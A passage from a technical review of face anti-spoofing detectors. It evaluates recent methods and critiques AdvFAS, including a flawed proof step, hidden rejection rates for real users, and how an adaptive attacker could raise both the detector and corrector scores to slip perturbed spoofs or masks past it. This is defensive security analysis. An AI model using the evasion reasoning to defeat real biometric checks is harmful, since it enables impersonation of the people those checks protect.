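Fang and colleagues tested detectors on new people but familiar types of attack. They measured the average classification error rate (ACER), which is the average of the share of attacks accepted and the share of real faces rejected. A plain ResNet-50 had an ACER of 1.35%, and their own detector, which adapts CLIP, had 0.52%. When they trained their detector on physical attacks and tested it on digital ones, or the other way round, its error rate averaged 22.42%.

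The ResNet-50 result suggests that the two tasks need not conflict. Deb and colleagues' single network did badly, but it had only four convolutional layers and was tested at a stricter false alarm limit. A larger network may be able to learn both kinds of cue without separate branches. UniAttackData may also be easier, since all its live faces come from one earlier dataset. ResNet-50's error rate rose to between 7% and 8% on two collections that merged data from several sources.

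### Separating the tasks with prompts

Many newer detectors keep one large pretrained network and separate the tasks with prompts, which are lists of adjustable numbers rather than written instructions. The network processes the prompts alongside the image, and they change which features it extracts. A developer can train a different prompt for each kind of attack with little computation, because the prompts are tiny compared with the network.

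HiPTune, the detector that accompanies UniAttackData+, arranges its prompts in a three-level tree. The top level distinguishes physical from digital attacks. The digital branch then splits into manipulation, adversarial attacks and generated faces. The adversarial branch splits further into pixel-level and broader changes. At each level, the detector compares the image with the available prompts and inserts the closest match.

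HiPTune's error rates on UniAttackData+ are much higher than the best results on the older dataset:

| Test on UniAttackData+ | HiPTune's ACER |
|---|---|
| New people, familiar attacks | 7.31% |
| New methods within familiar kinds of attack | 14.26% |
| Training on simpler attacks, testing on 3D masks and generated faces | 25.68% |

Only the first two tests include adversarial images among the attacks to detect. In the second, the number of videos corresponds to five adversarial methods that the detector had not trained on. The 14.26% error rate covers every kind of attack in that test, so the rate on adversarial images alone could be higher or lower.

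*Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* argues that the tasks of detecting physical and digital attacks conflict when they share a set of prompts, because their gradients mix and blur the cues for both. Its detector, SPL-UAD, therefore gives each task its own prompt branch. It also adds context from clusters of the text features that CLIP associates with each class.

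The evidence for this remedy is weak. SPL-UAD had an ACER of 28.09% on part of UniAttackData+, slightly better than the 29.60% of CFPL-FAS, an earlier CLIP-based detector. But CFPL-FAS did better on the other three measures, including the equal error rate (29.60% compared with 34.00%). Adding the context prompts and a form of data augmentation lowered SPL-UAD's ACER from 34.90% to 28.09%, but neither change isolates the effect of separating the two branches.

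SPL-UAD's score may not involve adversarial images. The four results for CFPL-FAS are identical to those in HiPTune's hardest test, whose test set contains only live faces, 3D masks and generated faces. If the two tests are the same, HiPTune's 25.68% is also better than SPL-UAD's result. But the stated sizes of the test sets differ, so the comparison is uncertain.

### Near-perfect scores on UniAttackData

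*DINO-VPT* (Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest error rates in its comparison on UniAttackData. Its detector adapts DINOv2, an image-only model, and needs no text model. A small routing network first decides whether the image looks live, physically attacked or digitally attacked. If it chooses digital, a second routing network decides whether the attack is a forgery or adversarial. Each choice determines which prompt the main network receives, and physical attacks don't affect the second choice.

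The ACER was 0.07% on familiar types of attack. It was 0.45% when the network was trained on digital attacks and tested on physical ones, and 0.81% when the two were swapped. The whole network has 87.4 million parameters and took 0.29 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card.

Much of the improvement on unfamiliar attacks came from simulated examples. During training, the team altered some live images to look like attacks and relabelled them as spoofs. Strong colour changes imitated prints, artificial moiré imitated replays, and geometric distortions imitated face swaps. Without these examples, the average error across the two unfamiliar tests was 16.55%. With them but no routed prompts, it was 4.04%, and with both it was 0.63%.

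These attacks were not completely unfamiliar, because the team knew which category was missing from each test and chose the simulated examples to fill that gap. An operator facing a new kind of attack would not have this information.

The result on adversarial images is even more surprising, because the network that achieved an ACER of 0.81% had never seen one in training, real or simulated. It had trained on prints and replays, with simulated face-swap artefacts, but the team had no reliable way to imitate adversarial images. About half the attacks in the test were adversarial. An ACER of 0.81% means the network accepted at most 1.62% of attacks. If that rate covers all the attacks together, it missed at most about 3.3% of the adversarial ones.

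One possible explanation is that the adversarial images in UniAttackData contain traces that have little to do with the perturbation. Fang and colleagues describe cutting out the face in each frame, altering it digitally and pasting it back into the original background. This may leave an edge or a difference in image quality that also appears in face swaps. A spoof with a perturbation added directly to the whole image would have no such edge. The tests do not check this explanation, but they give no reason to assume DINO-VPT recognises the perturbations themselves.

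DINO-VPT also does less well outside this dataset. Gallin-Martel and colleagues used four older collections of prints and replays, training on three at a time and testing on the fourth. The error rate averaged 9.71%, compared with 6.52% for the best image-only detector in their comparison and 1.33% for the best one that also uses language. The near-perfect scores on UniAttackData thus reflect a dataset whose live faces all come from the same source. Neither Gallin-Martel and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues report any attack on their own detector.

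### Describing evidence instead of dividing the network

In *MS-MFAD*, Yu and colleagues train one language model to describe the different evidence left by physical and digital attacks, instead of giving each type a separate branch. For deepfakes, human annotators mark the affected parts of the face, such as the eyes or hair. For displayed photos, they mark signs such as moiré, reflections and the edge of the screen, and for masks they mark the mask itself. Another language model turns these markings into written explanations for training.

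The larger of the two resulting models had an ACER of 3.57% on CelebA-Spoof and 1.01% on familiar kinds of deepfake. Its ACER was 35.90% on MFFI, the dataset of unfamiliar deepfakes, where it accepted 61.76% of the fakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a general-purpose model without this training, had a lower ACER there, 20.58%. An attempt to improve the smaller model with reinforcement learning raised its error rate on familiar attacks to about 42%.

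The training data cover 16 types of physical and digital attack but have no adversarial category, so this model does not learn to recognise perturbations. Yu and colleagues did, however, attack their own detector with white-box perturbations, which are closer to the threat that matters than the ready-made adversarial images. Their attack was probably too weak to establish robustness, but the papers on detectors trained on adversarial images, such as UniFAD and DINO-VPT, do not report even a test of this kind.

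## How can two coupled scores expose a wrong decision?

A classifier can be very confident in a wrong answer, but a second score trained on the classifier's mistakes can drop when the answer is wrong. AdvFAS, a spoof-detection framework by Chen and colleagues, multiplies the spoof detector's score by a second score between 0 and 1 and bases the decision on the product. According to their theorem, the product separates real faces from spoofs that the detector has wrongly accepted. But the theorem assumes that the second score is accurate on the attacked image, and an attacker would try to make it inaccurate.

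### Confidence and true confidence

The idea comes from image classification. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence is the largest of them. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares this with the true confidence, the probability of the correct class. If a network outputs 0.80 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.05 for "horse" on a perturbed picture of a dog, its confidence is 0.80 but its true confidence is 0.15. The two are equal when the network classifies an image correctly.

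Pang and colleagues wanted to reject wrong answers, whatever their cause, rather than perturbed images. An adversarially trained network still classifies more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so rejecting every perturbed image would discard many correct answers.

True confidence would be a much better basis for rejection than confidence. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with ten steps of PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was right 53.58% of the time. The team then rejected the lowest-scoring images, with a threshold that discarded at most 5% of the right answers. Accuracy on the remaining images was 57.23% when the score was confidence and 88.75% when it was true confidence. If the threshold discarded exactly 5% of the right answers, about four in five wrong answers remained when the score was confidence, and about one in seven when it was true confidence.

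If the confidence is above 1/2, the two scores together show whether an answer is right. When the answer is right, the true confidence, which is the probability given to the correct class, equals the confidence and is therefore also above 1/2. When the answer is wrong, the wrong class has more than half of the probability, so the true confidence is below 1/2.

Nobody can calculate the true confidence of a new image, meaning the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, without knowing that class. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained a small network to estimate it from the internal features of a frozen, already trained classifier. With $K$ classes, a true confidence above $1/2$ guarantees a right answer and one below $1/K$ guarantees a wrong one. The range between them is uncertain. It runs from 0.1 to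 0.5 with ten classes, but disappears with two, such as real and spoof. Corbière and colleagues used their estimates to predict a classifier's ordinary mistakes, and Pang and colleagues later adapted the approach to attacks.

### Learning the missing score

Pang and colleagues estimate the true confidence by scaling down the ordinary one. They call the result the rectified confidence:

$$R(x) = c(x)\cdot A(x)$$

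Here $c(x)$ is the confidence and $A(x)$, between 0 and 1, is the output of a small extra head on the classifier. During training, the correct class is available, so the true confidence $t(x)$ is too. The head learns to bring $R(x)$ close to $t(x)$ by lowering the binary cross-entropy, in the general form that allows targets between 0 and 1:

$$\text{BCE}(p, t) = -t\log p - (1-t)\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when the prediction $p$ equals the target $t$, so the ideal value of $A$ is $A^* = t/c$. That is 1 for every right answer, and 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19, for the dog in the example.

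A trained head will not be perfect. Suppose its error on an image, $|A - A^*|$, is at most $\xi/2$ for some $\xi$ below 1. (The original definition also allows a limit on the ratio of $A$ to $A^*$.) Pang and colleagues prove that if the confidence is above $1/(2-\xi)$, then $R$ is above 1/2 for a right answer and below 1/2 for a wrong one.

The proof takes two lines. For a right answer, $A^* = 1$, so

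$$R \ge c\left(1-\tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) > \tfrac{1}{2-\xi}\cdot\tfrac{2-\xi}{2} = \tfrac12$$

For a wrong answer, the true confidence $t$ is at most $1-c$, so

$$R \le c\left(\tfrac{t}{c}+\tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) = t + \tfrac{c\,\xi}{2} \le 1 - c\left(1-\tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) < \tfrac12$$

With $\xi = 0.2$, for example, the confidence has to exceed 0.556. Suppose a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.57 and a true confidence of 0.40. The ideal $A$ is then 0.70, and the actual value can be as high as 0.80, so $R$ is at most 0.46. For a right answer with the same confidence, $A$ is at least 0.9 and $R$ at least 0.51. The head's output $A$ is well above 1/2 for the wrong answer, but the product $R$ is low enough to expose the mistake.

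An operator can't check the condition for a particular image, because calculating $\xi$ requires knowing the correct class. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.7 covers every image on which $\xi$ is below 0.57, but the operator can't tell which images those are. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only about half of the adversarial images in their test met the theorem's conditions.

### Small gains in image classification

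In the main experiments, the team rejected images using only the rectified confidence, without the separate confidence threshold that the theorem requires. They used a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, and again set the rejection threshold to discard at most 5% of correct answers. With standard adversarial training, replacing ordinary confidence with rectified confidence raised accuracy on the accepted CIFAR-10 images from 57.30% to 58.21%. With two other kinds of adversarial training, accuracy rose by 0.9 and 2.2 points.

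These gains are small compared with what true confidence could achieve, and the extra head had learned only a little about telling right answers from wrong ones. Under ten-step PGD, the new network was right on 54.40% of all images and 58.39% of accepted ones, so it still accepted about four in five of its wrong answers.

However, the method added little training time or storage. Each pass through the training data took 320 seconds instead of 316, and the stored network grew from 44.74 to 45.27 megabytes.

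Pang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the rejection score together. The C&W attack needed changes of about 15 brightness levels to fool the classifier alone, and about 39 to fool it while keeping the rejection score above its median on the training images. With two existing rejection methods, the attack needed about 30 and 38 levels, so most of the increase came from having to fool a second score rather than from using this particular one.

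In a later test by other researchers, rectified confidence brought no benefit at the budget used in training. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, designed several adaptive attacks for each method. They counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded or if the system rejected or misclassified the unperturbed version. On CIFAR-10, the failure rate was 51.2% with rectified confidence and 50.0% for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the rates were 55.2% and 53.9%. With 1,000 test images per dataset, such small differences could be due to chance.

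Their own method lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to about 43%. It searches for a nearby image that the network classifies differently and rejects the input if it finds one. The search took ten PGD steps per image in their tests, while rectified confidence needs only one pass through the network.

### From rejecting answers to correcting a spoof score

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to a spoof detector with a single score $f(x)$, where 1 means real. They add a second output, the corrector $g(x)$, which is also between 0 and 1, and define the expected score as

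$$ES(x) = f(x)\cdot g(x)$$

The system accepts the face if the expected score is at least 1/2. As in the work of Pang and colleagues, the second output is trained to respond to wrong decisions rather than to perturbations. An ordinary mask can also fool the detector, and some perturbed spoofs do not fool it.

The training target for the expected score depends on whether the detector was right:

| Face | Detector's decision | Target for $ES$ | Ideal $g$ |
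|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Accepts (right) | $f$ | 1 |
| Spoof, perturbed or not | Rejects (right) | $f$ | 1 |
| Spoof, perturbed or not | Accepts (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| Real | Rejects (wrong) | 1 | $1/f$, which is above 2 |

The ideal value of $g$ is the target divided by $f$, so the corrector should leave a correct decision unchanged and cancel a wrong acceptance. The last row is a problem because $g$ can't exceed 1.

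Two losses train the network. The detector has its usual loss $L_{\text{spoof}}$, and the corrector loss compares the expected score with its target $T$:

$$L_{\text{cor}} = \text{BCE}\big(f(x)\,g(x),\, T\big)$$

The total is

$$L = L_{\text{spoof}} + \lambda L_{\text{cor}}$$

with $\lambda = 1$ by default. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives an ordinary spoof detector, so the method can be added to many existing designs by attaching a head and a loss term.

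The detector and the corrector share a backbone, which holds most of their parameters, and then split into two heads. At login, the image passes through the backbone once, whereas two separate networks would each have to process it in full. Training takes more computation because, like adversarial training, it requires a new perturbation for each spoof.

### One training step

A training step works as follows:

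1. Take a batch of real faces and spoofs.
2. For each spoof, compute a perturbation that pushes the detector's score towards "real".
3. Run the original images and the perturbed spoofs through the shared backbone and both heads.
4. Compute the detector's loss on the original images only.
5. Compute the corrector loss on all the images, with the target for each one chosen from the table.
6. Update the parameters to lower the total loss.

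Suppose the batch contains one live person and one printed photo. Before the update, the outputs and losses might be:

| Image | $f$ | $g$ | $f \cdot g$ | Target | Detector loss | Corrector loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live person | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Printed photo | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Same photo, perturbed | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0 | Not counted | 0.82 |

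The perturbed photo would pass, because its expected score is above 1/2. It also accounts for most of the corrector loss that training can remove. Cross-entropy doesn't reach zero when the target lies between 0 and 1, so even a perfect corrector would have a loss of 0.37 on the live person and 0.28 on the unperturbed photo. Its loss on the perturbed photo would be 0. The update therefore mainly lowers $g$ for the perturbed photo. If $g$ fell to 0.1 and $f$ stayed the same, the expected score would be 0.09 and the system would reject the photo.

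### Protecting the detector during training

The corrector is useful only if the detector still works on ordinary faces. Chen and colleagues use two measures to limit how much the adversarial images change the detector.

A mask sets the detector's loss to 0 for every perturbed image and leaves it unchanged for all other images. This is meant to avoid the drop in accuracy on clean images that often comes with adversarial training.

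The other measure stops the corrector loss, which also contains $f$, from sending gradients back through $f$ when the detector's decision is right. An ordinary detector with enough capacity and data learns to output the probability that a face is real, and without this measure the corrector loss could pull $f$ away from that probability.

When $g = 1$ and the target is $f$, the corrector loss is $\text{BCE}(f, f)$, which is about 0.33 at $f = 0.9$ and 0.06 at $f = 0.99$. If the gradient could flow through both occurrences of $f$, the network could lower the loss by making its score more extreme, even when the image didn't justify it.

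When the detector's decision is wrong, the corrector loss also trains the detector, because the gradient flows through $f$. For an accepted spoof, this loss is $-\log(1-fg)$, and its slope with respect to $f$ is $g/(1-fg)$. The slope is 1.36 for the perturbed photo in the example, so training lowers both $f$ and $g$. If $g$ fell to 0.1, the slope would be only 0.11. An effective corrector therefore removes most of the gradient to the detector's head, which may help the detector stay accurate on clean images. The gradients from both heads still change the shared backbone.

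### The separability theorem

The theorem for AdvFAS closely follows the one by Pang and colleagues. Let $\delta$ measure the corrector's error (not the size of the perturbation, as in earlier formulas), so that

$$|g(x) - g^*(x)| \le \tfrac{\delta}{2}, \qquad 0 \le \delta < 1$$

where $g^*$ is the ideal value. Take a real face $x_1$ and a spoof $x_2$, both with detector scores above $1/(2-\delta)$. The detector accepts both, so it is right about $x_1$ and wrong about $x_2$. If the corrector's error is within the limit on both images, then

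$$ES(x_1) > \tfrac12 > ES(x_2)$$

For the real face, $g^* = 1$, so $g$ is at least $1-\delta/2$. The expected score is then greater than

$$\tfrac{1}{2-\delta}\cdot\tfrac{2-\delta}{2} = \tfrac12$$

For the spoof, $g^* = 0$, so $g$ is at most $\delta/2$. Since $f$ is at most 1, the expected score is also at most $\delta/2$, which is below 1/2.

With $\delta = 0.4$, the detector's score must exceed $1/1.6 = 0.625$. The corrector gives at least 0.8 for real faces and at most 0.2 for accepted spoofs. A real face with $f = 0.9$ has an expected score of at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and passes. A perturbed mask with $f = 0.95$ has an expected score of at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so the system rejects it even though the detector's score strongly indicated a real face.

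The theorem doesn't cover a real face with $f = 0.55$. If $g = 0.8$, its expected score is 0.44, and the system rejects a person whom the detector alone would have accepted. A less accurate corrector makes this range wider:

| $\delta$ | Lowest $g$ for a real face | Highest $g$ for an accepted spoof | Score that $f$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.526 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.625 |
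| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.909 |

In the part about spoofs, the printed proof mistakenly uses $1/(2-\delta)$ as an upper bound on $f(x_2)$, although the theorem assumes that $f(x_2)$ is larger. With $\delta = 0.4$, this step would limit the expected score to 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125, but the mask in the example can reach 0.19. The conclusion is still correct, because the bound $f \le 1$ is enough to prove it.

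The mistake probably came from adapting the original proof. In that proof, a higher confidence in the wrong class lowers the limit on the rectified confidence, because it leaves less probability for the correct class. In AdvFAS, a higher score for a spoof instead raises the limit on the expected score.

### A product can only lower the score

Lemma 2, a companion result, states that the expected score is above 1/2 for a wrongly rejected real face and below 1/2 for a rightly rejected spoof. The claim about real faces can't be true. Since $g$ is at most 1, the expected score can't exceed $f$, which is below 1/2 for every rejected face. A real face with $f = 0.3$ would need $g = 3.33$ to reach its target of 1, but its expected score can be at most 0.3.

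AdvFAS can therefore change an acceptance to a rejection, but not the reverse. At a threshold of 1/2, it rejects every real user its detector rejects, and perhaps others. Training can still reduce wrong rejections by raising $f$, as in any spoof detector, but the corrector can't correct them at login.

The original method doesn't have this limitation, because it multiplies $A$ by the confidence in whichever class the network has chosen. For a real face with $f = 0.2$, the network's confidence in "spoof" is 0.8 and its true confidence is 0.2. The ideal $A$ is therefore $0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25$, and the low rectified confidence shows that the rejection was a mistake. Because there are only two classes, a system could then reverse the decision.

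For security, however, it may be better that AdvFAS can't turn "spoof" into "real". If a low second score could do that, an attacker could leave $f$ alone and lower the second score until the system reversed a correct rejection. In AdvFAS, a spoof needs high values of both $f$ and $g$ to pass. Neither can be below 1/2, and even 0.7 for both is too low, because their product is only 0.49. The system works much like two detectors in series, and it can also reject real users because they need two high scores too.

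Lowering the final threshold would let in more real users but could also let in more spoofs. With a threshold of 0.4, the real face with $f = 0.55$ and $g = 0.8$ would pass, but a spoof with $f = 0.45$ might pass too. The detector correctly rejects this spoof at a threshold of 1/2, so the corrector is trained to output 1 for it, and the spoof's expected score could be as high as 0.45.

### What the theorem takes for granted

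Because $\delta$ is below 1, the condition on the corrector requires $g$ to be above 1/2 for every real face the theorem covers and below 1/2 for every accepted spoof. A threshold of 1/2 on the corrector alone would therefore separate them perfectly. Multiplying by $f$ adds no separation and causes some real faces with middling scores to fail.

Under the original theorem, the product can expose a wrong answer even when the extra head outputs 0.80 for it, as the example with a confidence of 0.57 showed. AdvFAS loses this property because it sets the target for an accepted spoof to 0, whereas true confidence would be a small positive number such as 0.05. Pang and colleagues argue against training on such all-or-nothing targets because the network's confidence contains useful information about how certain an answer is.

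The product may still help in practice when the second output is less accurate than the theorem assumes. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy on accepted images under ten-step PGD and found 58.39% with the product and 56.97% when they trained and used the second output alone.

Chen and colleagues call the condition modest because any corrector better than a random guess will meet it. A constant output of 1/2 is always 1/2 away from an ideal value of 0 or 1, so any closer output has a $\delta$ below 1. But the corrector has to be closer on the particular image under attack. A corrector that is accurate on 99% of images can still output 0.9 for a spoof whose ideal value is 0. That error of 0.9 is larger than any permitted $\delta$ allows, so the theorem does not apply to that spoof.

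An attacker would look for such an image. In terms of the theorem, a robust guarantee would require the corrector to be accurate on every permitted perturbation of a spoof:

$$|g(x') - g^*(x')| \le \tfrac{\delta}{2} \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Neither the theorem nor the training procedure establishes this. Pang and colleagues expect the share of images that meet a similar condition under their own method to be close to the accuracy of certified classifiers, which come with a proof covering every permitted perturbation. Tramèr cites one with a certified accuracy of 33% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. This figure shows how much harder it is to guarantee accuracy under attack than to achieve good average accuracy, though it doesn't transfer directly to spoof detection, which has only two classes.

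Letting a classifier reject inputs doesn't avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Tramèr shows that the trade-off proved for some kinds of classifier also applies to those that can reject inputs, with the perturbation budget adjusted by a factor of two.

### Raising both scores at once

Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker can't succeed by attacking either the detector or the corrector. This is true if the attack targets only one of them and the other gives the correct output. For example, raising $g$ to 1 doesn't help a spoof with $f = 0.1$, and raising $f$ to 0.95 fails if $g$ falls to 0.2.

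But an attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the product directly. For a small change $u$ to the image, the expected score changes by approximately

$$\Delta ES \approx g\,(\nabla f \cdot u) + f\,(\nabla g \cdot u)$$

Training should make $g$ fall when a perturbation makes the detector accept a spoof, so the two terms may have opposite signs for a perturbation aimed only at $f$. But some small change will raise both scores unless one of the gradients is zero or they point in exactly opposite directions, which is unlikely with so many pixel values to adjust. Only testing can show whether the attacker can raise both scores far enough within the budget.

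The training targets may make this easier for some spoofs. For a spoof, the ideal $g$ drops from 1 at $f = 0.49$, where the decision is right, to 0 at $f = 0.51$, where it is wrong. A real network usually can't change its output that abruptly. Suppose a mask starts with $f = 0.45$ and $g = 0.95$, giving an expected score of 0.43. A perturbation that raises $f$ to 0.65 while $g$ falls only to 0.80 gives 0.52, and the mask passes. The attacker only has to keep $g$ from falling too quickly.

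Training as described doesn't prepare the corrector for this, because the perturbations are chosen only to raise the loss of the detector $f$, not to keep $g$ high as well. Since training perturbs only spoofs, the corrector could also come to rely on traces of that one attack.

Including $g$ in the attack used for training would address the first problem, an option Pang and colleagues mention for their own method. Such training could matter a great deal, because without it, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier for image classifiers was no better than older detectors.

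## How well does the coupled framework hold up when tested?

AdvFAS catches 92% to 98% of spoofs perturbed with PGD in tests on WMCA, and it is nearly as accurate on ordinary images as a normally trained detector. It does less well against patches, and it probably misses about half of the perturbed spoofs when an attack targets both of its scores. All these results come from the team that designed AdvFAS, and nobody appears to have published an independent attack on it.

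### Results against PGD

Chen and colleagues trained six networks in the ordinary way and again with AdvFAS, then attacked both versions with PGD. The table gives accuracy on WMCA:

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, perturbed | AdvFAS, clean | AdvFAS, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthNet | 91.10% | 22.15% | 87.32% | 92.01% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.58% | 5.59% | 90.26% | 98.03% |
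| ResNet-50 | 89.90% | 20.33% | 88.55% | 97.80% |
| CMFL | 86.57% | 2.11% | 86.10% | 95.90% |
| FAS-wrapper | 92.31% | 2.36% | 87.57% | 94.17% |
| PatchNet | 91.64% | 4.54% | 88.13% | 95.18% |

CMFL's adversarial accuracy rose from 2.11% to 95.90%, which is the paper's headline gain of 93.79 percentage points. ResNet-18 reached a higher accuracy but gained less, because its ordinary version had done slightly better.

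Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 4.7 points for five of the networks and rose by 2.7 points for ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues point out that the corrector can also reverse a network's mistaken acceptance of an ordinary spoof, which would raise clean accuracy. This may explain the rise for ResNet-18, but they report only one result per network, so it could also be chance variation between training runs.

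AdvFAS's adversarial accuracies are surprisingly high for a method of this kind. Rectified confidence, the method it builds on, reached only about 58% on the attacked CIFAR-10 images it accepted. Higher accuracies are plausible in spoof detection because there are two classes instead of ten and the attacker gains from only one kind of error. A weak attack could also produce them, and Chen and colleagues do not report the perturbation budget they used in testing.

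### How many real users does it reject?

Clean accuracy combines two different errors: rejecting real faces and accepting ordinary spoofs. Real faces make up 20.73% of the WMCA test images, according to Hamblin and colleagues. The AdvFAS version of DepthNet misclassifies 12.68% of clean images. It would reject 61% of real faces if all those errors were on real faces, or accept 16% of ordinary spoofs if all were on spoofs. Chen and colleagues don't report the rate of either error (BPCER for rejected real faces, APCER for accepted spoofs), so readers can't tell how the errors are divided.

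The adversarial accuracy narrows the range. An attacker can leave a spoof unchanged, so a good attack should succeed at least as often as no attack. DepthNet accepted 7.99% of perturbed spoofs. If it accepted no more than that share of ordinary spoofs, they would account for at most 6.33 of the 12.68 points of clean error. At least 6.35 points would then come from rejected real faces, so DepthNet would reject at least 31% of real users (6.35/20.73). The same calculation gives minimums of 38% to 51% for the other five networks.

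If DepthNet rejected 5% of real users, the limit in the US government's tests, it would accept 14.7% of ordinary spoofs but only 8.0% of perturbed ones. Perturbing a spoof would therefore make it less likely to pass, which would suggest that the network had partly learned to detect the perturbation itself, as the adversarially trained baselines seem to have done.

The team may also have attacked only spoofs that the detector already rejected, which could explain the numbers because the adversarial accuracy would leave out the detector's ordinary errors. DepthNet would then catch about 78% of all spoofs under attack instead of 92%, with 5% of real users rejected.

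These explanations are inferences, and they assume that the clean accuracy was measured on the whole test set. If any of them is right, the detector is less useful than it appears from the table.

### Patches and 3D masks

AdvFAS was less accurate against patches on WMCA, although it still did far better than ordinary training:

| Network | Ordinary training, patched | AdvFAS, patched | AdvFAS, clean |
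|---|---|---|---|
| DepthNet | 3.90% | 74.78% | 92.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 10.26% | 90.04% | 93.31% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.91% | 87.80% | 89.01% |

A quarter of the patched spoofs passed DepthNet, so an attacker with three independent tries would have a 58% chance of getting past it. For DepthNet and ResNet-50, the average of clean and adversarial accuracy is lower than the 89.64% a detector would get by rejecting everyone.

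DepthNet's clean accuracy is 92.16% in the patch test but 87.32% in the PGD test, although the clean images should be the same. The team evidently trained a separate version for each attack, so an operator could not install a single detector that has been shown to reach both 92.01% against PGD and 74.78% against patches.

On CASIA-SURF 3DMask, AdvFAS with DepthNet was correct on 99.75% of clean images and 99.88% of PGD images, compared with 99.59% and 31.30% after ordinary training. Its AUC was 99.12%, while that of AdvFAS with CMFL was 90.94%.

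The team's data split may have made this test too easy. WMCA's standard split puts each person in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and does the same with each mask or other spoof object, according to *Learning One Class Representations for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020). For 3DMask, Chen and colleagues took every third frame of each video and divided the frames in what they call an appropriate proportion, but they do not say that they kept people or videos apart. At 30 frames per second, neighbouring images would be a tenth of a second apart, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images in the test set.

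The 3DMask results also depend on the attack used in training. Chen and colleagues repeated the DepthNet experiment with two variants of FGSM. MI-FGSM takes several steps and carries momentum from one to the next, and DI-FGSM randomly resizes the image before computing the gradient. AdvFAS had a clean accuracy of 85.15% and an adversarial accuracy of 93.59% with MI-FGSM, compared with 94.39% and 87.64% with DI-FGSM. The clean accuracy with MI-FGSM is more than 14 points below that of ordinary training, although they write that clean accuracy varies only within a small range.

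### Printed glasses and masks made against face recognition

The physical test used DepthNet, with printed glasses computed against the spoof detector CMFL and 3D faces (masks and patches) computed against the face matcher ArcFace. The table gives the share of images judged correctly:

| Training | Ordinary images | Adversarial glasses | Adversarial 3D faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.96% | 20.37% | 93.21% |
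| AdvFAS | 85.08% | 88.48% | 78.09% |

AdvFAS greatly reduced the danger from the glasses but increased the danger from the 3D faces, raising the share of 3D-face images accepted as real from 6.8% to 21.9%. The 3D faces are designed to fool the matcher, so an intruder wearing one might pass both checks without attacking the spoof detector.

The value of this trade-off depends on what attackers do. An attacker who knew which object worked better would have succeeded on about 80% of images against the ordinary detector and 22% against AdvFAS. If attackers did not know, AdvFAS would accept fewer attacks overall as long as more than about 18% of the attacks used glasses. An operator who mainly expects attacks on the matcher would be better off with the ordinary detector.

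The corrector can't be directly responsible for the extra acceptances, because multiplying by $g$ can only lower a score. Either the detector inside AdvFAS gives these faces higher scores than the ordinary detector does, or the team used a lower threshold. Training the corrector also changes the backbone it shares with the detector, so learning to recognise patches may have weakened the features the detector uses to recognise masks. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so any such weakening didn't show up there.

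The drop could also come from a few recordings, because images from one video are very similar and a detector will often misjudge many of them together. The team extracted 1,555 face images of the 3D faces from videos of about ten seconds, using every tenth frame. At 30 frames per second, that would be about 30 images per video and 52 videos. The 15-point drop corresponds to about 235 images, or roughly eight videos.

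The test with the glasses is also limited, because it measures how well AdvFAS resists a patch that the team computed against a different detector, CMFL. An attacker with access to AdvFAS could design glasses for it.

### Attacking both scores

Chen and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on WMCA that try to fool the detector and the corrector together. They used four objectives:

$$L_{\text{spoof}}+\eta L_{\text{ens}}, \quad L_{\text{spoof}}+\eta L_{\text{cor}}, \quad L_{\text{det}}+\eta L_{\text{ens}}, \quad L_{\text{det}}+\eta L_{\text{cor}}$$

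Here $L_{\text{spoof}}$ is the detector's training loss, $L_{\text{det}}$ targets the detector's score directly, and $L_{\text{cor}}$ targets the corrector's score. $\eta$ is the weight on the second term. As $\eta$ rose, accuracy fell and then levelled off with $L_{\text{spoof}}$, but stayed roughly constant with $L_{\text{det}}$.

The paper emphasises that the average of clean and adversarial accuracy stayed at 70% or more. But the attack doesn't touch the clean images, so any fall in the average comes entirely from the perturbed ones. With a clean accuracy between 87% and 90%, an average of 70% implies an adversarial accuracy of

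$$2 \times 70\% - 87\% = 53\% \quad \text{to} \quad 2 \times 70\% - 90\% = 50\%$$

This is an inference, because the paper doesn't state the adversarial accuracy in words or name the network it attacked. If it is right, about half of the perturbed spoofs got past AdvFAS under the most effective of the four attacks. An attacker with three independent tries would then have about a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once.

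Under adaptive attack, the coupled framework's accuracy drops from over 90% to about 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not fall significantly, but a drop this large is hard to describe that way. The result is still much better than that of ordinary training, which caught between 2% and 22% of spoofs under plain PGD, and it is close to what Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier achieved for image classifiers.

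### Did the team attack the product itself?

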